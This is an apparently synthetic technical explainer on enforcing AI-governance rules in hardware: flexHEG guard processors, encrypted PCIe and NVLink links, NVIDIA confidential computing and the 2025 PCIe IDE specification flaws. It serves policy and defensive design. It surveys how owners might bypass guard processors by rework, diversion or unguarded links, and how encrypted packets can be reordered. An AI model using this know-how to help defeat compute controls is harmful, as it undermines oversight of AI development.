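# Encrypting an AI accelerator's links with keys held by an external security processor

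## AI accelerators, guard processors and the problem of bypass

An AI accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and using AI models. NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in data centres, which it calls graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit (TPU). Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, and very few companies can make them, so several groups have proposed building rules about AI development into the hardware. Some proposals add a separate security chip, called a guard processor, on the wires between an accelerator and everything it connects to. The guard processor inspects the data passing through and blocks work that breaks the rules.

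An owner who objects to the rules can try to rewire the board to bypass the guard processor. One possible remedy is to let the accelerator communicate only over encrypted links whose keys the guard processor holds. Few published sources analyse this combination, although engineers have documented most of its parts separately.

### Inside an accelerator server

An accelerator depends on several other components. The host, a server CPU with its software, sends it programs and data and collects the results. The model's numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. The accelerator usually connects to the host through PCI Express (PCIe), the general standard for attaching devices to a computer. It sends most traffic to other accelerators, called peers, over a faster dedicated link such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which often runs through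 separate switch chips. A network interface card carries data to other servers, and a small computer called the baseboard management controller monitors the hardware over a separate network.

These connections differ greatly in speed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give rough figures for NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022:

| Connection | What it joins | Approximate H100 bandwidth |
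|---|---|---|
| HBM | Accelerator and its own memory, inside one package | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink | Accelerator and peers | 900 GB/s |
| PCIe | Accelerator and host, and onward to the wider network | 128 GB/s |

The layout limits where a guard processor can go. Memory traffic never leaves the package, so a chip elsewhere on the board cannot intercept it. A guard processor on NVLink has to handle about seven times the traffic of one on PCIe. One in the network card has less traffic to handle, but NVLink traffic does not pass through that card. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink, and the network cards carry only traffic that enters or leaves the rack.

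### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed design with a guard processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, originated the concept. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set it out in August 2024. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), described a possible design component by component. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, another part by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers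 uses between states.

Proposed rules include a cap on the computation used for one model, a limit on training dataset size, a licence requirement for computations above a certain size, compulsory safety evaluations during training, and encryption that keeps a model's weights on approved devices. A quorum of governments could set the rules and change them later through signed updates. A guard processor could stop its accelerator if the owner failed to install updates on schedule, for example every three months.

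To enforce the cap on computation, for example, each guard processor could count the floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) behind an intermediate result. When that result moved to another accelerator, a signed receipt with the count would go with it. Petrie and colleagues suggest in the interim report that a guard processor could then block any operation that combined results whose combined count exceeded the cap. A result that reached another accelerator by a route the guard processors didn't cover would arrive without a receipt, so the count would miss the operations behind it.

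Dalrymple originally aimed for a set of rules that the device would enforce by itself, without reporting to any authority. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues had concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible in early versions, both technically and politically. They widened the definition to include devices that only help an owner prove claims about past use. Enforcement is the harder case for link encryption because it has to work even when the owner no longer cares about proving such claims.

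Three parts of the design matter here. The first is the guard processor, which the flexHEG reports call a secure processor or guarantee processor. Its designers want it to be small and open source so that governments that don't trust each other can all audit it.

The second is the interlock, Petrie and Aarne's term for a flexHEG component on the accelerator's main data path. If all data and instructions must pass through the interlock, the guard processor can monitor and control them without relying on the accelerator's own reports. The accelerator can then remain a black box, which helps when its design is a trade secret. An interlock could be a block on the accelerator die, a small chip beside it, part of the memory, or a separate relay on the network. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card is the most promising version for outsiders to build, partly because data centres can already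 replace their network cards with another maker's.

The third part is the secure enclosure, a casing around the accelerator and guard processor that reveals physical tampering or responds to it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when it is pierced. If the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure immediately wipes secret keys or permanently disables the accelerator. Proposed ways to disable the accelerator include tiny one-time switches throughout its circuitry and a reactive material that burns it.

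Funding for this work has been modest so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in expected grants, including $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The recipients include the companies Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, as well as several university groups. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* later called for a three-year programme of around $30 million.

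The memo's target was compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures power use, which is far short of an interlock. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses flexHEG under on-chip metering and rates that whole category "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four readiness levels. Ansari also calls the guard processor a single point of failure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), citing earlier feasibility work, treats most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that nobody can yet build from.

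### How an owner could bypass the guard processor

A guard processor on the accelerator's wires controls only the traffic that passes through it, and the owner, who has physical possession of the board, can try to wire around it. Bypass means using the accelerator at useful speed without the guard processor's rules applying. The definition includes speed because getting a few results over a slow maintenance port does little to help an owner train a large model.

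The memo's first requirement is that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. A separate guard chip makes this requirement hard to meet. Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip in the interim report because outsiders could audit it more easily and manufacturers could reuse it across accelerators, but they noted that tampering or interception in the supply chain might yield "unrestricted accelerator chips".

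Bypass can come about in at least three ways:

- **Rework.** The owner physically alters the board, for example by removing the guard processor or rerouting the accelerator's connections. This requires possession of the board, suitable equipment and a way past any enclosure. If the accelerator works normally with whatever is on the other end of its wires, the result is an ordinary accelerator.
- **Diversion.** Someone takes accelerators out of the supply chain before anyone has fitted guard processors. There is then no enclosure to open. Petrie and Aarne count this as an advantage of putting the guard processor on the accelerator die, where one manufacturing step produces both.
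- **An unguarded link.** The board stays as it was, but useful traffic takes a connection that the guard processor does not cover. NVLink traffic inside a rack would do this if the only guard processor were in the network card. Petrie and Aarne propose that such a card could also read the accelerator's memory directly, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify those readings.

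The enclosure is flexHEG's main defence against rework, but it is uncertain how strong it would be. In April 2025 only four devices on the market held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and all four protect chips that give off far less heat than an accelerator, which can produce up to 1,200 watts. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could break the best enclosures. A year later Petrie and Aarne wrote that states likely can, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

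Maintenance also weakens the protection an enclosure gives, because technicians have to open it regularly to get at failed machines. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones.

Petrie and colleagues suggested another defence in a footnote to the interim report. Bypass might fail if the accelerator were "cryptographically paired" with a particular guard processor so that it could not operate without it. They gave no design for this, and listed how to pair separate components securely among the open questions.

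### The owner as adversary

Most computer security protects an owner's machine from outsiders, but here the attacker is the owner, who may be a government. The owner has physical access to the hardware for as long as the attack takes and can destroy some devices while learning how to open others. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) presented the concept as a list of security requirements. One is that limits on use must hold whatever the owner tries, "even if the owner has covert help from foreign governments".

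Petrie and Aarne divide such owners into covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary, such as an AI company under domestic regulation, breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection. The company would have to confine the secret to a few trusted employees and limit physical tampering to a few devices that it could report as lost. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees. A state that secretly violates a treaty is also covert, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the task and might have helped design the guard processor.

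An overt adversary, such as a state that openly leaves a treaty, can turn inspectors away, assign thousands of engineers to its existing stock of accelerators, and use any method that works across the whole stock. Seals do not deter it because it has no need to hide tampering. The remaining obstacle is getting each accelerator to run at useful speed.

The number of devices an attacker needs also matters. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing confidential data might take a single compromised device, whereas escaping a licensing scheme could take thousands or millions. When an attacker needs many devices, the defender may be able to tolerate a bypass that requires expensive rework on each board, but not one that uses a secret from one accelerator to unlock all the others.

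Writers disagree about how hard bypass must be. The memo's requirement leaves almost no room for failure. Petrie and Aarne ask only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, non-state groups and nation states, and argues for tamper-evident assurance, modeled on International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, over absolute tamper-proofing. That standard is reasonable against a covert adversary, but evidence of tampering does little against an overt one. Encrypted links are most interesting against an overt adversary, since they might keep a rewired accelerator useless after the inspectors have gone.

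### The cryptography that the remedy needs

Suppose an accelerator and a guard processor share a symmetric key, a secret used for both encryption and decryption. The accelerator uses the key to generate a keystream of random-looking bits. It then combines each bit of its message with a bit of the keystream using XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. A message 1011 with keystream 0110 becomes 1101. The guard processor generates the same keystream and applies XOR again to recover 1011. Someone with a probe on the wire reads 1101 and learns nothing about the message except its length.

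AES-GCM, a common method for fast links, works like this on a larger scale. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a key. To encrypt the *i*-th block of a message, the sender computes

C*ᵢ* = P*ᵢ* ⊕ AES*ₖ*(N, *i*)

where P*ᵢ* is the original block, C*ᵢ* the encrypted one, ⊕ stands for XOR, *k* is the key and N is a nonce, a number that the sender uses for one message only. The nonce need not be secret. GCM, or Galois/Counter Mode, also computes a short authentication tag from the encrypted data and the key. If anyone changes a bit on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the message. The tag can cover parts that have to stay readable, such as an address, as well. Encryption that includes such a check is called authenticated encryption. Without the check, an attacker could alter messages blindly, even without being able to read them.

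A nonce must never repeat under the same key, because the keystream would repeat too. If the accelerator sends a second message, 0010, with the old keystream 0110, the wire carries 0100. Applying XOR to the two encrypted messages cancels the keystream and gives 1001, the XOR of the two original messages. An eavesdropper who can guess the first message can then work out the second. In GCM, a repeated nonce can also expose the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which would let an attacker forge messages. Hardware therefore usually counts nonces upward and changes the key before they run out.

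The method suits fast hardware, because circuits can prepare the keystream before the data arrive and process many blocks in parallel. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 simple operations per byte. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would therefore take 900 × 10⁹ × 75 operations a second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Encrypting its PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. These order-of-magnitude figures cover only the encryption, so they don't resolve Ansari's objection that nobody has published the performance cost of routing all traffic through a guard processor.

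Symmetric encryption requires two chips to share a key, but it does not provide a way to establish one when the owner controls every wire between them. Public-key cryptography addresses this. Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key.

Suppose the manufacturer gives an accelerator a permanent private key, its identity key, and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to accelerator number 4711. The guard processor checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, which it already holds. It then sends the accelerator a fresh random number to sign, and a valid signature shows that the identity key is present on the other end. In the same exchange, the two chips can agree on a session key, a temporary symmetric key for the bulk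 traffic. The accelerator can also use its identity key to sign a statement about its firmware and settings, a process called attestation. Industry standards already cover these steps, including SPDM for authentication and key agreement, PCIe IDE for encrypting the link and TDISP for attaching a device to a protected virtual machine.

A certificate proves only what its signer attests to. If the accelerator accepts a session key from any chip, its owner can replace the guard processor with another chip. The two must authenticate each other for the accelerator to distinguish the guard processor from a substitute.

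FlexHEG already includes encryption, and Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol by which guard processors exchange session keys with one another. In their interlock design, encryption protects data that leave the enclosure, while the enclosure wall protects the link between the accelerator and the guard processor. They remark that if the secure boundary were a single chip, the data leaving that chip should ideally be encrypted. If the same principle were applied to a separate guard processor, encryption would begin inside the accelerator. An owner who removed the guard processor and connected the host directly would then lack the key needed to decrypt the link's traffic.

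That step is an inference from the published design. Its drawback is that encryption starting inside the accelerator relies on the accelerator to protect its secrets and reject every connection that lacks the right key, while the interlock was attractive because nobody had to trust the inside of the accelerator. What must be true of the accelerator, the guard processor and the other connections on the board for encryption to defeat rewiring?

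## How encrypted accelerator links work today

Chip makers built today's encrypted accelerator links for confidential computing, which lets a customer use a rented computer without trusting the company that runs it. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the CPU encrypts. The hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to divide a server among customers, can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV.

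A program can encrypt data before handing them to a network card, which only passes them on, but an accelerator has to compute on the data and so needs them in readable form. If the data cross the PCIe wires to the accelerator unencrypted, anyone with a probe can read them. Two methods, both of which start with SPDM, protect the data on those wires. With PCIe IDE, circuits at each end of the link encrypt the packets. With the method that NVIDIA introduced on its Hopper accelerators, which include the H100, software encrypts the data in the host's memory before the accelerator fetches them.

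### Authenticating the accelerator

SPDM comes from the industry body DMTF. It defines a conversation between a requester, normally on the host, and a responder inside the device. On a standard PCIe device the two exchange their first messages unencrypted, through a mailbox among the device's registers. The conversation has four main parts:

1. The requester and the device settle on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
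2. The device sends its certificates for the requester to check.
3. The device attests to its firmware and settings by signing hashes of them, which the requester can compare with the values it expects.
4. The two sides run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, from which they derive the same session keys.

Diffie–Hellman lets two parties establish a shared secret over a wire that someone else is reading. Suppose both sides publicly agree on the prime 23 and the base 5. The requester picks a secret number, 6, and sends 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8. The device picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19. The requester then computes 19⁶ mod 23 and the device computes 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get 2, the shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 would have to find one of the secret exponents to compute it. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary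 computer with the numbers real systems use.

Someone who controls the wire could try to run a separate exchange with each side, read the traffic, and pass it along. The device therefore signs a record of the conversation, including the two exchanged numbers. If the requester received a different number from the one the device sent, the signature does not match and the requester abandons the session.

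### Delivering the link keys

The SPDM session is too slow for bulk traffic because firmware handles its messages. On a PCIe link, it is used mainly to carry a second set of keys to the faster circuits that encrypt that traffic. The IDE key-management protocol, IDE_KM, defines the messages for this.

On the host side, a trusted component called the TEE security manager (TSM) runs the protocol. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas such as these virtual machines. The TSM loads each key into the CPU's PCIe port, called the root port, and sends a copy to the device inside the SPDM session. After the device acknowledges each key, the TSM sends a message that puts the new set into use.

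The two ends agree on the session keys, but the TSM supplies the link keys. Whoever runs the requester's end of the SPDM session therefore knows every key on the link.

A protected connection, which the standard calls a stream, uses six keys, one in each direction for each of three broad kinds of PCIe packet. The kinds are writes, which need no answer; reads and other requests that do need one; and completions, which are the answers. PCIe sometimes lets a packet of one kind overtake a packet of another, so IDE numbers and encrypts each kind separately. The hardware has room for a second set of keys, so the TSM can load fresh keys while the old ones are still in use.

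### What IDE encrypts and what it leaves visible

IDE uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. The nonce contains a 64-bit packet count, which the sender and receiver each keep themselves instead of sending it with the packets. If someone removes packet 8 in transit, the receiver checks packet 9 with its count at 8, and the authentication tag does not match. A repeated packet fails in the same way. After a failure, the stream is no longer secure, and the host has to set it up again. Each tag takes 96 bits, and up to eight packets can share one to save bandwidth.

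IDE encrypts a packet's payload but normally leaves the header readable, although the tag protects the header from alteration. Someone with a probe can therefore see whether a packet is a read or a write, how long it is, which device sent it and which memory address it concerns. Newer versions of the standard can optionally encrypt part of the header, which hides some of the address. IDE doesn't cover the small messages that manage the link, such as acknowledgements, because it works one layer above them.

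In confidential computing, these headers could leak information, because patterns of addresses and sizes can reveal something about a customer's model. They would matter less to an owner who wanted to run a rewired accelerator, since reading them does not help anyone produce a packet that the accelerator would accept.

Headers stay readable because packets often pass through PCIe switches, which need the address to route them. IDE has two kinds of stream. A link stream protects a single hop between neighbouring ports, so a switch decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next hop. A selective stream runs from the root port to the device, and switches in between forward the payload but cannot read it. *PCI/IDE*, a change that added IDE support to Linux, covers only selective streams because security managers mostly expect those. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) note in *NVIDIA Secure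 AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that any switch between the CPU and the accelerator must still support passing IDE traffic through.

### Locking and accepting the device

Encrypting the wires does not stop the hypervisor from reconfiguring the accelerator after the customer has checked it. TDISP deals with this. It gives the device a security manager of its own, the DSM, and puts each device interface (a whole accelerator, or a share of one that the hypervisor can assign to a virtual machine) into one of four states:

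- **Unlocked.** The hypervisor can configure the interface freely. The interface holds no customer data.
- **Locked.** The TSM has asked the DSM to freeze the configuration. The virtual machine can now inspect a report of the settings, along with the device's certificates and firmware hashes.
- **Run.** The virtual machine has accepted the device, which can now read and write its private memory directly.
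- **Error.** Something has changed a locked setting or broken the secure link. The device has to keep any confidential data from leaking until the host resets the interface.

When the DSM locks an interface, it returns a random number that the later start request must include, so an old start request does not work on a newly locked interface. Once the interface is running, its packets carry a bit that marks them as trusted, and the CPU lets them reach only the memory of the virtual machine that accepted the device.

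*PCI/TSM*, the patch series that adds TDISP to Linux, divides the work between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor sends the TSM requests to secure the link and assign the device, while the virtual machine validates the configuration and moves the device into the run state. AMD describes a similar process for its version, SEV-TIO, in which the device enters the customer's trust boundary only after the customer's virtual machine retrieves the device's identity and configuration.

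### Who holds the keys on a standard PCIe link

With IDE and TDISP, the TSM controls the keys at the host's end. On Intel's processors, the TSM is the TDX module, which is Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU. According to the technical notes *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)*, the keys pass through the module and never reach the hypervisor. On AMD's processors, firmware on a small security core inside the CPU package acts as the TSM. The operating system still does tasks such as setting up the IDE registers on each port, but without access to the keys.

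Operating systems have only recently begun to support any of this. Williams (2025), an engineer at Intel, posted the eighth version of *PCI/TSM* at the end of October 2025. It went into Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, and KernelNewbies (2026) lists PCIe link encryption among that version's main features. According to the summary that accompanied the code into the kernel, Linux 6.19 has the common framework and a driver that sets up link encryption on AMD's hardware, but only skeleton support for the TDISP operations that bind a device to a virtual machine and let the virtual machine accept it.

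Intel's equivalent, TDX Connect, was also unfinished at that point. Intel had said that its Xeon 6 processors supported the feature but that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025. In December 2025, Intel (2025) still expected the first production release to come with an upcoming version of the TDX module.

### Hopper's staging buffers

NVIDIA left the PCIe ports unchanged, which let it release a confidential mode before these parts were ready. An H100 in this mode cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, and the host cannot access the protected part of the accelerator's memory. Both can access a region of ordinary host memory called a staging buffer or bounce buffer.

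To send data, software in the virtual machine encrypts it with AES-GCM and copies the result into the staging buffer. One of the accelerator's copy engines, which are circuits that move data, fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into protected memory. Results come back by the same route in reverse. The method works without support from the root port or any switch because the payloads are always encrypted on the wires and in the buffer. The drawback is that the CPU has to do the extra work of encrypting and copying everything in software.

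The host's copy of every key is also held in a different place, the customer's own protected virtual machine, because NVIDIA's driver runs there and acts as the SPDM requester. The responder is firmware on the accelerator.

The best public account of this system is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. They assigned one of a server's eight H100s to a protected virtual machine. Much of NVIDIA's software is closed, so they modified the open parts, intercepted calls between components, and inspected what appeared in shared memory.

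They found that one SPDM session produces a single master secret, from which the two ends derive 44 keys for three sets of engines on the accelerator:

6 (GSP) + 6 (SEC2) + 8 × 2 × 2 (copy engines) = 44

The GSP, a small processor that manages the accelerator, has two keys for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory faults. SEC2, a security processor that checks signed instructions, has three pairs of keys, each with one key for encrypting data and one for signing. The remaining 32 keys belong to eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for user programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel.

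The engines use separate keys, so a message meant for one does not work on another. Each channel on a copy engine also keeps its own counters, which block replayed messages as they do on an IDE link.

### Metadata that stays in plaintext

Gu and colleagues then examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the accelerator. They assumed an attacker who controls the host and can read and change anything in shared memory.

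| Route | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The contents are encrypted. Queue positions and message headers are readable, and an attacker can change the queue positions. |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data are encrypted, but timing reveals something about the size of a transfer. |
| Reports of memory faults | The reports are encrypted. One visible pointer shows when a new fault occurs, which is a low risk. |
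| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and accelerator automatically | Most structures are protected. The queue for the SEC2 channel that sets up the others is not, although SEC2 checks signatures on the instructions themselves. |
| Wiping of freed memory | The instructions are signed but readable. The signals that report completion have no protection. |
| CUDA, the software through which programs use the accelerator | Unknown, because the relevant code is closed. |

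Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of GSP command and compared what the driver sent with what appeared in shared memory. An attacker could not read or forge a command's contents, but could reorder commands, repeat some or cause the accelerator to miss some by altering the plaintext queue positions. They call this a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the metadata as well. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

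The timing result came from 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone who could only time the commands could tell large transfers from small ones.

The gap in memory wiping probably comes from a hardware limitation. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, and there are no keys for traffic from SEC2 to the driver, so SEC2 cannot protect its report that a wipe is complete.

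The paper treats these weaknesses as risks to a customer's privacy and the correctness of their work. If a guard processor were approving the commands, the weaknesses would also matter for governance, because an owner who could alter the queue positions might make the accelerator carry out the commands in a different sequence from the one approved. GSP commands mostly manage the accelerator's resources, so this would not directly yield uncounted arithmetic. But it suggests that a design for governance should authenticate the queue as well as the commands in it, which the Hopper method does not fully do.

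### Inline encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware for TDISP and IDE. With inline encryption, the accelerator reads and writes the virtual machine's private memory directly while circuits at the two ends of the link encrypt the packets. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster than a staging buffer because it removes the shared memory and the copying in and out of it. It would also close some of the gaps that Gu and colleagues found, because an IDE stream encrypts every payload that crosses it. Programmers currently have to decide which structures to encrypt and can overlook one.

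Software support has lagged behind the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described inline encryption as a future option that would require a compatible CPU. That same month, NVIDIA (2025) declared the confidential mode of its B200, a Blackwell accelerator, generally available, but with a staging buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's notes for a later driver, version 590, still listed staging buffers as the only method on either generation. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* describes a reference design by Intel and NVIDIA that uses them on Blackwell accelerators as well as on the H100 and H200. NVIDIA's driver notes from August 2026, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), list a fix for "bounce-buffer CC modes". Staging buffers were therefore still in use then, though the notes do not show whether an inline mode was also available.

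PCIe carries only part of an accelerator's traffic. NVIDIA's confidential mode for eight linked Hopper accelerators leaves NVLink unencrypted, while Blackwell can encrypt it.

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, confidential mode is also incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read an accelerator's memory without going through the CPU. Petrie and Aarne's proposed guard in the network card would inspect the accelerator's memory through this kind of direct access. An owner of current NVIDIA products apparently has to choose between that access and an encrypted PCIe link.

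### Three flaws in the IDE specification

In December 2025 PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in IDE. The Hacker News (2025) credits four Intel employees with finding them. The flaws are in the specification, so a chip that follows it correctly could still be vulnerable. To exploit them, an attacker needs either physical access to the link or low-level control of the host.

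AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) explains that CVE-2025-9612, called Forbidden IDE Reordering, may let an attacker replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection, so that the receiver uses out-of-date data. This is probably possible because writes, requests and completions have separate counters. If someone delays all the writes and lets the completions through, every counter still advances in the right order, but a completion may arrive before a write it should have followed.

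CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection, concerns reads that time out. A device labels each read with a number, which the standard calls a tag (unrelated to the authentication tag), and the answer carries the same number. If no answer arrives in time, the device stops waiting and may use the number again. It can then mistake a late answer to the old read for the answer to a new one, possibly one that belongs to a different customer.

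CVE-2025-9614 (Delayed Posted Redirection) can arise when a device moves from one virtual machine to another. If the hardware does not clear old packets and change the keys completely, a delayed write from the previous user may take effect in the new user's session.

AMD and Intel both rate all three at 1.8 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, the usual severity scale for security flaws. Intel also gives a score of 3.0 on the older CVSS 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the reordering flaw at 5.1, a medium score.

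The proposed fix, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", is a draft change to the standard. TLPs, or transaction layer packets, are the packets that IDE protects. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) reports that PCI-SIG will include the change in versions 6.5 and 7.1, and that makers of version 5 hardware can apply it too. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of such flaws, lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. It gives no reason for NVIDIA's status, but it may be that NVIDIA's confidential modes were using staging buffers at the time and did not rely on IDE.

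The low ratings reflect both the limited damage and how hard the attack is for most people. Intel's scores assume the attacker already has privileged access to the machine, which few people in a cloud data centre have. An owner trying to escape a guard processor has that access from the start, so the scores understate how easily such an owner could attempt the attack.

The damage would still be limited, because none of the flaws as described reveals a key or lets an attacker create a valid new packet. An owner could not use the flaws to run an accelerator after removing the guard processor that held its keys. The reordering flaw matters most for governance because it might let an owner reorder data that a guard processor had already inspected.

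### Whom these links protect

According to NVIDIA's white paper, one aim of confidential computing is to protect a user's data from the "owner/operators of the systems". An owner attacking a guard processor has the same physical access as those operators, so the technology looks promising for governance.

A cloud customer asks for the encryption and checks that it is working. A company that trains models on its own cluster, however, is both the operator and the customer, so it can leave confidential mode off, and the accelerator will work normally. If it turns the mode on with a Hopper accelerator, NVIDIA's driver keeps the keys in a virtual machine that the company controls. With IDE, the keys are inside the CPU's security manager, but that manager secures the link for whoever is using the machine and has no rules about AI to enforce.

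The checks are also mostly one-way. The virtual machine examines the accelerator's certificate and firmware before sending any data. SPDM lets a device demand a certificate from the requester in return. This check is optional, and a cloud customer gains little from it. A design with a guard processor would depend on it, so that the accelerator could reject a substitute guard processor.

The two purposes also call for protection against different attacks. NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service, since an operator can always unplug the machine. This exclusion is also acceptable in governance, because an owner who cuts the link only loses the use of the accelerator. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its internal connections. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip,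 but a state with thousands of accelerators could accept losing some.

A guard processor placed on an IDE link between the CPU and the accelerator is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to read or change what passes through. Stopping interposers is one of NVIDIA's stated goals. If the CPU and the accelerator set up a selective stream between themselves, the guard processor can read the packet headers but not the encrypted payloads, and any change it makes to a packet invalidates that packet's authentication tag. It would need the keys to inspect the payloads, but on today's links only the accelerator and the CPU, or software running on that CPU, hold them.

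## Giving the link keys to an external processor

To hold link keys, a guard processor would have to take over a role that the CPU or its software has today. It could do this in at least three ways:

- **Inline guard.** The accelerator's encrypted link ends at the guard processor, which decrypts each packet, inspects it, and encrypts it again for the next link.
- **Key issuer.** The guard processor supplies keys to both ends of a link, and the traffic flows directly between them.
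- **Network-card guard.** The guard processor is part of the server's network card and encrypts whatever leaves the server.

| Design | What the guard processor sees | What it can stop | What it must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline guard | Programs, data and results on the link, in readable form | Any single packet or command | All the link's traffic: on an H100, 128 GB/s for PCIe and 900 GB/s for NVLink |
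| Key issuer | Which chips ask to connect, and when | A whole connection | A few hundred bytes of keys per connection |
| Network-card guard | Data entering and leaving the server | Transfers between servers | About 100 GB/s on a fast current card |

### The inline guard

An inline guard has the most control, because it can drop any packet that breaks a rule. FlexHEG's interlock is one version. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guard processor access to a simple part of the data path, such as a buffer, and direct control of the encryption circuits, while other hardware does most of the high-speed work. An easier version would only read the buffer and not encrypt anything itself.

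*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working controller of this kind, built to bring confidential computing to accelerators that lack it. The controller sits between the accelerator and the PCIe bus. Software in the customer's protected virtual machine encrypts data with a key it shares with the controller, which decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. The controller checks each packet's type, sender, destination and address against a table of rules, then blocks the packet, decrypts and verifies it, verifies it without decrypting, or lets it through unchanged. The prototype ran language models on five accelerators from three makers and slowed the models by at most about 6%.

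An external chip can therefore filter PCIe traffic without much delay, but the prototype falls short of a guard processor. The accelerators are unmodified and receive plaintext, so the design relies on a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors to guard against rework. The filtering rules are also based mostly on a packet's source and destination. To enforce a cap on computation, the controller would also have to interpret the commands inside the packets.

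NVLink would be harder to filter. The prototype's fastest PCIe connection carried about 64 GB/s, counting both directions, and an H100's NVLink carries about 14 times as much. Wang and colleagues think their method could extend to other connectors if the packet format were open and the headers readable.

### The key issuer

A guard processor that only issues keys has far less work to do. A PCIe IDE stream uses six 256-bit keys, so the processor would deliver 192 bytes of keys to each end, however much data the link then carried. A small chip that outsiders can audit could easily do this, and it would not need a redesign each time the links became faster.

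The drawback is that the guard processor gets very little information. It can detect which chips request keys and when, but the programs and data do not pass through it. It can refuse to issue keys or, if the keys expire, stop renewing them. This would be enough to limit how many accelerators work together, a rule that Petrie and colleagues proposed in the interim report as a minimal baseline. It would not be enough to cap the computation used for one model, because the guard processor cannot count operations it cannot observe. It would have to rely on the accelerator's own count, and flexHEG's designers wanted to avoid trusting the accelerator.

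PCIe raises another problem because the host's end of the link, the root port inside the CPU, also needs the keys. In *ACAI* (2023), a design for using accelerators with Arm's protected virtual machines, a trusted monitor on the CPU sets up fresh IDE keys whenever an accelerator is attached. The design requires that only this monitor can access the root port's configuration. An external guard processor could not load keys into the root port of such a CPU, so a key issuer would need the CPU maker's cooperation.

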